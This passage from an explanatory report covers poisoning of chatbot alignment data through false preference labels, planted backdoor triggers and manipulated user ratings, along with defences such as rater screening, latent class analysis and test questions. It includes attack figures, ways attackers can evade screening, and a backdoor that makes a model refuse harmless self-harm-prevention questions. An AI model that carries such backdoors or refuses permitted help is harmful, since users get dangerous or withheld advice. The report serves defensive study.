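"Partly at random" means choosing randomly among the pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter reply. Choosing the pairs carefully lengthened the answers more and did less damage to safety, so the attack was more effective and less noticeable. The team also made a version that lengthened answers mainly when the question contained a particular common word. Its answers were longer than the honest model's for 70% of those questions and 54% of the others.

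An attacker may be able to achieve the same effects with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a reward model summarizes each reply as a limited set of features. Different sets of flipped labels can push those features by the same total amount, and they then produce the same reward model. When there are many more pairs than features, an attacker has many equivalent sets to choose from, some much smaller than others. The number of flips in a published attack is therefore an upper limit on the number needed for the same effect. The proofs assume that the attacker knows the whole dataset and can adjust the probability of each label, which no real rater can do.

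### Someone who can add whole examples

Some raters also write the prompts. In a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, the person who wrote each prompt also picked the better of two replies. An attacker who does both can plant a backdoor, bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The attacker puts the trigger in harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as better.

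Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* by altering Anthropic's data and training versions of LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 212 of the pairs (0.5%) was enough to corrupt the reward model. It still scored the safer reply higher about 75% of the time when the trigger was absent, but only 44% of the time when it was present.

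The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. It stayed safe until about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, and then it gave harmful answers to triggered prompts even on subjects the attacker had never touched. A corrupted reward model isn't sufficient in RLHF because the chatbot writes its own replies during training, and the reward model can only reward a harmful reply to a triggered prompt if the chatbot writes one. This seldom happens when few prompts are poisoned. Poisoning 3% of the pairs was enough if the attacker concentrated on one subject, or if the developer ran the reinforcement learning twice over the same prompts.

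The 5% figure applies when nobody checks the labels and the developer reuses the attacker's prompts in the final stage. Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker. They also point out that a developer can't find the poisoned examples by looking for harmful prompts, because safety data is supposed to contain them.

DPO seems to offer less protection than standard RLHF. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, planted backdoors in three open 7-billion-parameter models by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They put the minimum for standard RLHF at 4%. The difference is probably because DPO trains the chatbot directly on the pair, including the harmful reply, so the chatbot doesn't need to generate that reply itself. But 0.5% was the lowest share that worked in any of their attacks, and the RLHF figure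 comes from different experiments, so the true gap may be less than eightfold.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 models in eight scenarios and found that size alone didn't make them more resistant to poisoning. The harm had a log-linear relationship with the share of training data that was poisoned, which implies that harm rises gradually and that even a small amount of poison has some effect.

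An attacker who publishes a whole dataset has the most control, because they write the replies too. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that contain a backdoor but also improve a model's score on a public test, which gives developers a reason to use them. They trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to imitate the examples, of which 2% to 10% were poisoned. In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the test score improved and the backdoor worked 82% to 100% of the time.

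One of the planted behaviours was refusing harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. The attack used a dataset of harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse, which a developer might download to reduce over-refusal. In some scenarios, the developer had a language model generate new examples from the poisoned ones and then removed any that were too similar to the test. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time.

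### Why the figures differ

The published percentages describe different kinds of success. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates several measures that researchers tend to mix up, including how often an attack works, how well the model otherwise performs, how much data the attacker has to poison, and whether the effect survives further training. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on another. The number of poisoned examples also varies much more than the percentages suggest:

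| Study | Share poisoned | Approximate number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | 1% | 100 | Model chose false headlines 73% of the time, up from 34% |
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | 212 | Reward model usually preferred harm when it saw the trigger |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.5% | 510 | Reward model's safety score fell by 9 points |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% | 2,100 | Chatbot gave harmful answers to triggered prompts |
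| *RLHFPoison* | 5% | 16,500 | Chatbot's answers were longer on 73% of prompts |

The amount of false data an attacker needs depends largely on how narrow the attacker's aim is. Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs. In 200 of them, one reply gives careful advice about stopping diazepam and the other gives dangerous advice, and honest raters always preferred the careful one. An attacker adds 300 similar pairs with the opposite label. About 0.3% of the data is now false, but the dangerous advice wins 60% of the comparisons about diazepam. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on these labels would score the dangerous advice about 0.4 points above the careful advice. An attacker who could flip existing labels would need to flip only 101 to put the dangerous advice ahead. To reverse the developer's standards on every subject, the attacker would have to add more than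 100,000 false pairs.

The example assumes that the reward model learns nothing about diazepam from data on other subjects. In practice, honest labels about other medicines would probably limit the attack somewhat, but the attacker's share of the relevant data would still matter more than their share of all the data.

A theoretical result makes this more precise. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyze a simplified form of DPO in which each label gives the model a push and training stops where the pushes balance. If the attacker could place the model exactly where they wanted it, the honest labels would push it back, and so would DPO's penalty for moving far from the starting model. Let $G$ be the strength of that combined push. Flipping one label changes the total by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets,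 so the attacker needs

$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{G}{2\beta}$$

If $G$ is 40 and $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, no attack with fewer than 200 flips can fully succeed, and the number needed may be much higher. Some targets are impossible to reach, because flipping can only reverse comparisons that the dataset already contains. A rater can't teach a chatbot about an invented animal if none of the replies mentions it.

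The formula may also explain why researchers disagree about whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025) in which the number of false pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. Hillel's team cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number needed stays nearly constant. Both can be right, because more honest data about the attacker's subject increases $G$ and the number of false labels needed, while more honest data about unrelated subjects barely changes either. Collecting another million ratings therefore adds little protection for subjects that few honest users rate.

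This difference greatly affects how much work an attack takes. The BlenderBot 3 data contained about 107,000 user ratings. To make up 10% of the total, as in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, manipulative users would have needed to add about 11,900 false ratings, which would take roughly 200 hours at a minute each. To make up 1%, they would have needed about 1,080 ratings, or 18 hours. But if 100 false ratings are enough regardless of the amount of unrelated data, one person could supply them in under two hours. Those ratings would be less than 0.1% of the total, a tenth of the lowest share that Hillel and colleagues report for their dilution test.

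### What has happened outside experiments

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which users changed a major chatbot by submitting false ratings. The best-known failure involving ratings, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, did not require false ratings.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outsiders can't see which ratings a company trains on, and the company may have no obligation to report an attack it discovers. It may also miss an attack. The attacks by Hillel's and Shi's teams left general test scores nearly unchanged, and a developer is unlikely to test the particular claim or habit an attacker chose.

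False ratings are also easy to overlook among honest mistakes. If the reviewers' verdicts on samples of BlenderBot 3's replies hold for all the ratings, about 30% of them, or some 32,500, were wrong. Adding a hundred deliberately false ratings would hardly change that figure. But a hundred coordinated ratings can do more harm than all those honest mistakes if the mistakes are scattered over many subjects, as the random flips in Shi's experiment were.

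On the other hand, the attack may really be rare. An attacker can't tell whether a company uses a particular rating, and may wait months for a new version to see whether anything changed. People who only want a harmful answer for themselves can try to get one from the chatbot immediately. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who profits from what other users are told, such as a trader spreading false news about a company or a criminal who wants programmers to leave out a security check.

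Hillel and colleagues, who have informed major providers about their attack, acknowledge that commercial chatbots may have safeguards that outsiders can't assess. The providers can find out much more easily whether such attacks happen, because they can see which account gave which ratings.

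## Screening users by their record

One false rating looks like an honest mistake, but several from the same account can form a pattern. In 2022, Ju and colleagues at Meta based a defence on this. It compares each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other labels, and treats users as untrustworthy if their labels differ from the predictions too often.

### The procedure

Ju and colleagues designed the method for users who submit messages and mark them safe or unsafe, but a developer can apply it to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the same way:

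1. Split the labeled examples into equal parts, called folds. Five is a common number.
2. Set one fold aside, train a classifier on the others, and have it predict the labels in the fold it hasn't seen. Repeat this for every fold.
3. Compare each label with its prediction, and count how often each user disagrees with the model.
4. Remove the suspicious examples, the suspicious users, or both.
5. Train a classifier on the remaining data and use it to clean the validation set, a small separate set that determines when training stops. Then train the final classifier.

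The folds are necessary because a model tends to reproduce the labels it has trained on, including the false ones.

Suppose a user labels ten messages and lies about eight, and the model is right about all ten. Removing examples that disagree with the model discards the eight false labels and keeps the two honest ones. Removing users discards all ten, because this user's share of disagreements is above the developer's cutoff. The combined method discards the users with the worst records, then removes individual disagreements from everyone else's labels.

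The researchers also tried a softer version that gives each example a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha t + (1 - \alpha)\bar{t}$$

Here $t$ is the trust in the example, meaning the probability that the model gave to the user's label. If the model thinks a message has a 40% chance of being unsafe, the label "safe" has a trust of 0.6 and the label "unsafe" has a trust of 0.4. The average trust of the user's other examples is $\bar{t}$. The developer chooses $\alpha$, and a value of 1 ignores the user's record completely. (One sentence in the paper says that 0 does this, which contradicts the printed formula.)

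With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.5, a user's record can reverse the decision about an example:

| Trust in the example | Average trust of the user's others | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Remove |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | Keep |

The model slightly agrees with the first label, but the user who gave it is usually wrong. It slightly disagrees with the second, but that label came from a user who is usually right, so the method treats the model as mistaken.

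### Testing the method on known manipulators

Developers rarely know which of their users are manipulative, so Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, a test in which the manipulative users are known. It uses 30,000 messages that paid workers wrote for an earlier study. Half are ordinary, and half are attempts to fool a classifier, for example with abuse that contains no swear words. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and falsified some of the labels according to the user's type.

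Each training set had only 200 examples, because more would have made the task too easy. Half the users were manipulative, except in one comparison where everyone was honest. The researchers then tested the final classifier on 1,000 correctly labeled messages. The error rates give safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would score 50%:

| User type | No screening | Remove examples | Remove users and examples | Perfect knowledge |
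|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: labels everything correctly | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Flips 80% of labels, on subtle messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Submits only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

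"Perfect knowledge" means removing exactly the false labels, which only the experimenters could do. The classifier still makes more errors than it does when trained on honest data, because it has fewer examples to learn from.

When users flipped 80% of their labels, the combined method removed most of the damage that perfect knowledge would have removed. Removing only users was less effective, with an error rate of 23%. It discarded the correct labels of the users it caught and kept all the false labels of the users it missed. The soft score had an error rate of 15%.

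The combined method worked, but it also removed many examples it should have kept. Against the same users, it found 83% of the examples it was looking for, but these made up only 54% of everything it removed. That is acceptable when about 40% of all labels are false, as they were here, but may not be when the share is closer to 1%. The row for honest users suggests that needless screening does little harm on average, though that test can't show whether the lost examples included rare and valuable ones.

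### When the manipulators are the only source

Screening made the last case worse. Every method that removed or flipped labels raised the error rate from 21% to between 28% and 38%.

The method needs honest labels that contradict the false ones, but it had none for subtle abuse because the honest users had submitted only ordinary messages. The models learned about subtle abuse entirely from the manipulators, so they predicted "safe", matching the false labels. They probably also became too likely to classify other unsafe messages as safe, which would make an honest "unsafe" label look suspicious. When the method removed individual examples, it caught only 12% of the manipulators' examples, and 71% of those it removed came from honest users.

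That can't be the whole explanation, because removing whole users eliminated 63% of the false examples and no honest ones, yet produced the highest error rate of all, 38%. The paper doesn't explain why. The validation set had only 24 examples, and false labels in it may have led the researchers' software to stop training at the wrong time or choose a bad cutoff.

The same problem could arise on any narrow subject that few honest users rate. In the earlier example, an attacker adds 300 false preference pairs about diazepam to a dataset with 200 honest ones. With five folds, each model trains on about 240 false pairs and 160 honest ones. It learns to prefer the dangerous advice, so the honest raters seem to disagree with it too much.

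If all 300 false pairs come from one account, the developer can prevent this by keeping each user's examples in the same fold. The model that checks the attacker's labels then learns about diazepam only from honest raters. But if the attacker used thirty accounts, most of them would be in the training data whichever fold was held out, so grouping examples by user would hardly help.

A better remedy is probably to compare users' feedback with the predictions of a model trained only on trusted labels, which manipulative users can't influence. Those labels would have to include subtle examples of the relevant harm, or the predictions would give no basis for doubting anyone's feedback.

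### The check on real conversations

The researchers also tried the soft score on conversations from BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 527 user messages from 81 conversations, with three workers judging each message. An existing safety classifier supplied the trust scores. For several values of $\alpha$, taking the user's other messages into account identified the poor messages more accurately than judging each message alone.

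This is good evidence that bad messages tend to come from the same people, but weaker evidence that the method can find manipulative raters, because the users in this check hadn't rated anything. Many of the poor messages may not have been hostile. In the data the sample came from, workers judged 31% of user messages to be poor, but only 42% of those were rude or inappropriate. The others were, for example, off topic or nonsensical. The team also didn't train a model on the cleaned conversations, so the check doesn't show whether cleaning them would have helped.

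Xu and colleagues later applied user removal to BlenderBot 3's real ratings. This made their reward model slightly more accurate, which shows that the removed ratings were worse than average, but not that the users who gave them were dishonest.

SafetyMix seems to have no published replication. The closest follow-up, *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023), proposes a different way to infer the correct labels and notes that checking users against held-out predictions depends on many users acting in good faith. The evidence for SafetyMix therefore still comes mainly from a small, 128-million-parameter classifier trained on data from simulated users.

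### The cost of screening a reward model

With five folds, the full procedure takes seven training runs: one for each fold, one to clean the validation set and one for the final model. This is trivial for a small classifier but expensive for a reward model with billions of parameters. A developer could save money by screening with a smaller model, if that model can recognize false labels well enough.

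Another option is to use reward models that already exist. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference pairs. One trains eight reward models on the data to be cleaned. Another has six public reward models vote on each pair, which takes less compute and worked better. Removing the pairs where most of the six disagreed with the label gave the highest average score on all four datasets, as measured by a separate reward model.

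Yeh and Li also found that removing suspicious pairs usually works better than flipping their labels. On a public safety dataset, a chatbot trained on the original data scored 6.32. Removing the pairs that the six models had voted against raised the score to 8.48, but flipping their labels lowered it to 3.18. Flipping helps only when the other label would be right, and in some pairs both replies are bad or the prompt is too vague to answer well. In SafetyMix, too, when users had flipped 80% of their labels, flipping labels left more errors (23%) than removing examples (19%).

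None of the 13 methods uses information about who gave each label, so they lack the main advantage of screening users. Yeh and Li also had no record of which labels were false. They could measure whether cleaning improved the chatbot, but not how many false labels the cleaning found or how many correct ones it discarded.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that tracks raters and needs no folds. It learns a trust value for each rater while it trains the reward model. The value rises if the rater tends to agree with the model and falls towards zero if the rater's choices look random. If the rater consistently disagrees, the value becomes negative and the method reverses that rater's labels, since labels that are always wrong are as informative as correct ones.

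This method was developed for systems that learn from comparisons of sequences of actions, and it depends on the reward model being roughly right at the start. An attacker who knows about the label reversal could lie about easy questions until their trust value became negative, then give honest labels on the subject they cared about so that the developer would reverse them.

### Users with short records

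The simulated users in SafetyMix had about ten examples each. Real users often have fewer. BlenderBot 3's users gave about 2.5 ratings in each conversation where they rated anything. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, users had cast an average of 2.7 votes each by January 2024, according to figures from *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

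Suppose the model disagrees with 20% of honest labels and 80% of false ones, and the developer removes anyone who disagrees with it more than half the time. If manipulative users always lie, the chance of being removed is:

| Ratings per user | Honest user | Manipulative user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 97% |

With three ratings each, these odds look tolerable until one considers how few users are likely to be manipulative. If 10 users in 1,000 are, the developer removes 9 of them along with about 103 honest users. With ten ratings each, the developer removes nearly all of the manipulators and only about 6 honest users. (This assumes that honest disagreements are random. An honest user with unusual opinions or specialized knowledge might disagree with the model every time.)

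Chatbot Arena has its own test of users' voting records. In a trial on 50 users, it caught about 90% of the anomalous ones but also wrongly flagged 30% to 40% of the normal ones. A developer might accept that false alarm rate if flagged users only went to a reviewer, but it would be far too high for removing people automatically.

Paid raters are easier to screen because they have longer records. Chiang's team lists 143 raters for a dataset of 338,704 conversations that Anthropic released in 2022, or about 2,400 conversations each. But Anthropic chose not to filter them by how often they agreed with others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the company as saying it banned only a few people whose work was very poor. Anthropic hoped varied data would be about as valuable for the money as a smaller, more carefully filtered dataset.

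Removing people from a dataset can change what gets labeled harmful, as well as shrink the dataset. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding raters who gave highly inconsistent answers reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. They consider much of the excluded data to be noise, so the new labels may be better. But a developer who treats screening as routine cleaning could change the standard of harm without noticing.

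For paid raters, the developer can also mix in questions with known answers, a technique that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) discusses. This is hard to do with ordinary users, because testing whether they will report a bad reply would mean deliberately giving them one. The developer can instead have a reviewer judge a few replies that a user has already rated. That costs money for every user checked, so it makes sense mainly for accounts that rate a lot or whose ratings would noticeably affect training.

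A new user has no other examples for the soft score to average, so the developer must choose a starting value. If it is 0.8, a newcomer's label needs a trust of only 0.2 to reach the cutoff of 0.5, and an attacker can open a new account for each lie. If it is 0.2, the label needs a trust of 0.8, and the developer will discard many honest ratings from people who rate once and never return. A low starting value seems safer for ratings that reward a reply on a dangerous subject. A high one may be better for complaints if a reviewer will read them anyway.

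### Attackers who build a good record

Screening by record depends on dishonest users lying often, but an attacker can lie rarely. Someone who wants to change a chatbot's advice about one drug can rate everything else honestly and keep a good record.

Under the assumptions in the last table, a user can lie in about half of their ratings before their expected share of disagreements reaches the cutoff of one half. To submit 100 false ratings, they would need about 200 ratings in total, which takes a little over three hours at a minute each. If the developer lowers the cutoff to 30%, the attacker can lie only about one time in six and needs about 600 ratings, or ten hours. But the stricter cutoff would also remove 12% of honest users with ten ratings, up from 0.6%. The combined method does better because it also removes individual labels that don't match the model's. It would catch about 80%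 of the lies, but it would also discard a fifth of all honest labels.

The soft score has a worse problem, because a user's honest ratings can keep their false ones in the data. Suppose a user gives 95 honest ratings with an average trust of 0.9 and 5 false ones with a trust of 0.15 each. Judged alone, each false rating would fall far below the cutoff of 0.5. But the user's other ratings average 0.87, so each false rating scores 0.51 and stays in.

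The developer could count a bad record against a rating without counting a good record in its favour. This would close the loophole but also discard surprising labels from reliable users, including reports of errors that the model can't detect.

Research on Chatbot Arena shows how easily a little honest behaviour can hide an attack. Its test begins by asking how unusual each vote is. If only 5 of 100 earlier voters preferred chatbot B to chatbot A, a new vote for B gets

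$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{100 + 1} \approx 0.06$$

The test then adds up $-2\ln p$ over all the user's votes and flags the user if the total is too high for that number of votes. Three votes like this one give a total of 16.9, just above the limit of 16.8 (at a 5% significance level spread over five checks). If the user also casts seven votes that nearly everyone agrees with, the total hardly changes, but the limit for ten votes is 37.6, so the user is no longer flagged. Chiang and colleagues found that the anomalous users their test missed had misbehaved only some of the time.

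Other researchers have tested this kind of evasion. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates attackers who promote one chatbot on the site. A related detection test caught attackers who voted at random when their chatbot wasn't involved, but missed those who copied the public ranking in those votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), an attacker who cast about 20% of their votes as an ordinary user would reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the attack's effect.

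The website can publish a slightly false ranking to catch people who copy it, since their votes will then differ from those of ordinary users. A chatbot developer has no obvious equivalent, because ratings of a chatbot are usually private and an attacker can look ordinary by rating most replies honestly.

An attacker might also behave well for months before starting to lie. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) simulates a similar attack on a memory shared by several AI agents. One agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then added contradictory information for another 100. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the system to restrict it. A plain average of good and bad acts would have ended near 0.5, so the system evidently gives more weight to bad ones. Even so, some false information gets in before the score falls.

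A developer who trains in batches has an advantage over a system that must respond immediately. The method developed by Ju and colleagues examines all of a user's ratings together, so lies at the end of a batch also reduce trust in the ratings at the beginning. But an attacker who rates honestly throughout one batch and lies in the next benefits if the developer carries over the old record. The developer could give old ratings less weight and keep a separate record for each sensitive subject. An account with 500 honest ratings of recipes would then have no reputation when it first rated advice about diazepam.

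Keeping a separate record for each subject makes an attack more work to prepare, since attackers would have to build a reputation by rating medical advice honestly, and those ratings would improve the data they were trying to corrupt. Separate records also leave honest users with even shorter records, because their few ratings are divided among several subjects.

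## Comparing users with one another, and telling dissent from manipulation

Usually only one person sees a given reply, so a developer who doubts a rating has no other ratings of that reply to compare it with. The developer can get some by asking several other users to rate the same reply. This cross-rating also prevents attackers from choosing the subject of the replies they rate. Suppose 5% of raters are manipulative and the developer picks five raters at random for each reply. Manipulators will be in the majority on about one reply in 860. To be in the majority on one reply in ten, they would have to make up about a quarter of all raters.

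A majority vote treats the five raters as equally reliable. If the raters have rated enough of the same items, the developer can do better by estimating how reliable each rater is.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for estimating each rater's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method was developed for patient records, which contain many measurement errors. In the model, every item has a hidden true label and every rater has an error pattern. For safety labels, the pattern consists of the percentage of safe replies the rater calls "unsafe" and the percentage of unsafe replies the rater calls "unsafe". These might be 30% and 99% for an overcautious rater, 50% and 50% for a careless one, and 95% and 5% for a liar.

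The developer knows neither the labels nor the error patterns, but can use each to estimate the other:

1. Guess each reply's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error pattern.
3. Use the error patterns to calculate how likely each reply is to be unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

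After the first round, step 2 works with fractions of replies. Suppose a user has rated 20 replies whose current probabilities of being unsafe add up to 6. If the replies the user marked unsafe account for 5.4 of that 6, the new estimate is that the user recognizes 90% of unsafe replies.

Two raters aren't enough for this. Their votes can combine in four ways, and the frequencies of those combinations give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the share of unsafe replies and two error rates for each rater). With three raters, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns.

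The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. This assumption fails if the same alarming words mislead all the honest raters, or if attackers agree on which replies to lie about. The hidden label may then represent whatever those raters have in common, not harm.

### Decoding consistent liars

In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Michael Ilagan applies latent class analysis, a model of this type, to chatbot safety. He illustrates it with two users whose error patterns are already known, in an example where 70% of messages are safe. User 1 labels 9% of safe messages and 86% of unsafe ones as "unsafe". User 2, a troll, labels only 35% of safe messages but 73% of unsafe ones as "safe".

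Suppose user 1 calls a message unsafe and user 2 calls it safe. A majority vote would be tied. The model multiplies the probabilities for each possibility and compares the results:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.86 \times 0.73}{0.3 \times 0.86 \times 0.73 + 0.7 \times 0.09 \times 0.35} \approx 0.90$$

User 2's "safe" is evidence that the message is unsafe. If both users had said "unsafe", the probability would have been only 63%.

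To test the method, Ilagan simulated 50 users labeling 200 real messages whose correct labels were known. Five users labeled each message, so each user labeled about 20. Either half or 90% of the users were trolls, and they corrupted either 80% or 95% of their labels. To corrupt a label, "diligent" trolls reversed the correct one, and "lazy" trolls picked one at random. The honest users got 5% of their labels wrong.

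When 90% of the users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When the same share of users were lazy trolls who corrupted as many labels, latent class analysis was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

Arithmetic explains the difference. With the diligent trolls, a single label is right 14% of the time, and a majority of five is right for only about 2% of messages. Reversing the majority vote therefore makes it right for about 98%. With the lazy trolls, about 58% of messages have no honest rater. The trolls' labels for those messages are right 52.5% of the time, so reversing them doesn't help.

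The method also takes little computing power, because it uses only the table of votes and not the text of the messages. Ilagan ran 8,000 simulations in about 2.2 hours without a graphics processor. He lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with the screening method tested on SafetyMix. Each user had to label about five times as many messages as they would have without the overlap. The method can't use anyone who gives every message the same label, and it needs at least twice as many messages as users.

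The simulated trolls lied at the same rate about everything, which made the task easier. Both the model and screening by record would count someone who lied only about diazepam as reliable. Random assignment protects better against this, because such a user and enough accomplices to win the vote would seldom be assigned the same reply.

### Finding out which group is safe

Latent class analysis sorts messages into two groups without determining which group is safe. It fits the votes equally well if honest users and trolls swap roles. Ilagan therefore assumes that most messages are safe and labels the larger group as safe. This assumption was true in his simulations, where either 10% or 30% of messages were unsafe.

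A decent chatbot produces mostly safe replies, but the replies a developer sends to raters may not be typical. Just over half of the disliked replies in the BlenderBot data were bad. If the developer collected cross-ratings only for disliked replies, the bad group would be the larger one, and the method would reverse every label. The same could happen with a set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies. Ilagan also warns that small batches can by chance contain mostly unsafe messages.

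When this assumption fails, nearly all of the labels are wrong, and the trolls appear to be the reliable users. A few trusted labels would usually prevent this. If the two groups are otherwise accurate, five trusted labels that are each right 90% of the time will identify the safe group about 99% of the time. The developer should probably use trusted labels even when the assumption seems obviously true.

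### Comparing replies from two chatbots

Another method estimates a user's reliability without showing them anyone else's conversation. ChatGPT sometimes gives a user two replies and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with different models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often than not, while careless users should choose it about half the time.

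If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

An attentiveness of 1 means the user always judges carefully, and 0 means the user picks at random. If $\mu$ is 0.9 and a user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, the estimated attentiveness is 0.5. The developer can estimate $\mu$ from a few dozen comparisons judged by experts. The main version of the method assumes $\mu$ is the same for all users, which is doubtful if some ask mostly about programming and others about their relationships.

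Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on the rest. In four tests, removing these users raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. With two equally strong models, removing users did not change the win rate, as the formula predicts.

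The method needs many comparisons from each user. If $\mu$ is 0.74, an attentive user with 50 comparisons should choose the stronger model about 37 times, give or take 3, and a careless user about 25 times, give or take 4. With only three comparisons each, the two are nearly impossible to tell apart.

It is also designed for careless users, not manipulative ones. Attentiveness can't be negative, so a user who deliberately picks the worse reply counts as careless. Allowing negative values would identify users who consistently do this, but it might also flag people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's shorter answers. To use it for harm, the developer would need to know which of two models is safer, and the more capable one isn't necessarily safer.

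### Hidden test questions

Cross-rating also makes it practical to test ordinary users with questions whose answers are known, because the developer chooses what they see. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two requirements for such questions. The answer should be nearly certain, since a mistake on a debatable question reveals little about the rater. The question should also look like all the others, so that raters don't take special care with it.

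The researchers tested the second requirement on 90 people recruited online. Some were checked with ordinary-looking comparisons that a reward model was very confident about, and others with obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". The researchers then measured how accurately people answered the remaining questions. The difference in accuracy between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one was larger with the ordinary-looking checks, so those were better at identifying careful raters.

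They recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred test questions, and warn that too few leave the check open to attack, presumably because raters who work together could compare notes and identify the questions that all of them received. Even with a large set, raters who know about the test may do just enough work to pass. The variance of a test's result normally falls exponentially with the number of questions $n$. When raters adjust their effort to the test, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little more than half.

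A developer could have experts check raters' ordinary work instead. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that on three of four preference datasets this would take 100 to 500 checked labels per rater, because so many comparisons are close. They point out that a company able to pay for this could simply hire the experts as raters. They propose showing each rater some comparisons twice, since a careful rater will nearly always repeat their earlier choice, while a careless one will repeat it about half the time.

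Repeating a question is fair to people with unusual opinions, because it compares each person's answers only with their own. But repeated questions and test questions both mainly detect carelessness. Liars can be consistent, and they can answer the test questions correctly and lie only about the subject they care about.

### Signs of coordination

A developer who can't identify attackers from their labels may be able to identify them from their other behaviour. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking when raters work and how long they take, as well as their answers. Someone who rates a 300-word reply after three seconds hasn't read it. A group of accounts is more suspicious if it shows several signs together, such as opening on the same day, using the same device, submitting nearly identical prompts and giving ratings within the same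 hour.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A family may share a computer, a university may share an internet address, and many people may complain at once because something has gone wrong. For example, ChatGPT users who objected to the flattery in the April 2025 update would have had good reason to send similar complaints on the same weekend. A developer who discarded sudden bursts of similar ratings would lose such warnings when they were most useful.

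Shared mistakes are another sign. Suppose two accounts have rated the same 50 replies and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about a given reply about once in 100 times, and only about one such pair in 7,000 will share five or more mistakes. But 1,000 accounts make almost 500,000 pairs, so if they all rated the same 50 replies, about 70 pairs would share that many mistakes by chance. Real accounts rarely overlap so much. In Ilagan's simulation, two users had fewer than two messages in common on average. A developer with data like that would have to look for groups of similar accounts rather than pairs.

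Mistakes in common don't prove that people are working together, either. They may share an opinion, or know something that the other raters don't.

### When a sincere minority looks like an attack

Ten users might mark the chatbot's standard advice about coming off diazepam as harmful because they have come off the drug themselves and think the schedules in its replies are too fast. Ten others might mark the same replies as harmful because they sell a "detox" supplement and want the chatbot to stop recommending a gradual reduction. Both groups agree with other users about everything else. Their labels are identical, so no method that uses only these labels can tell the groups apart.

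*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, errors or unclear instructions, and "signal" when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The former patients' ratings are signal by this definition. The sellers' ratings fit neither category, because they are deliberate but don't reflect what the sellers believe.

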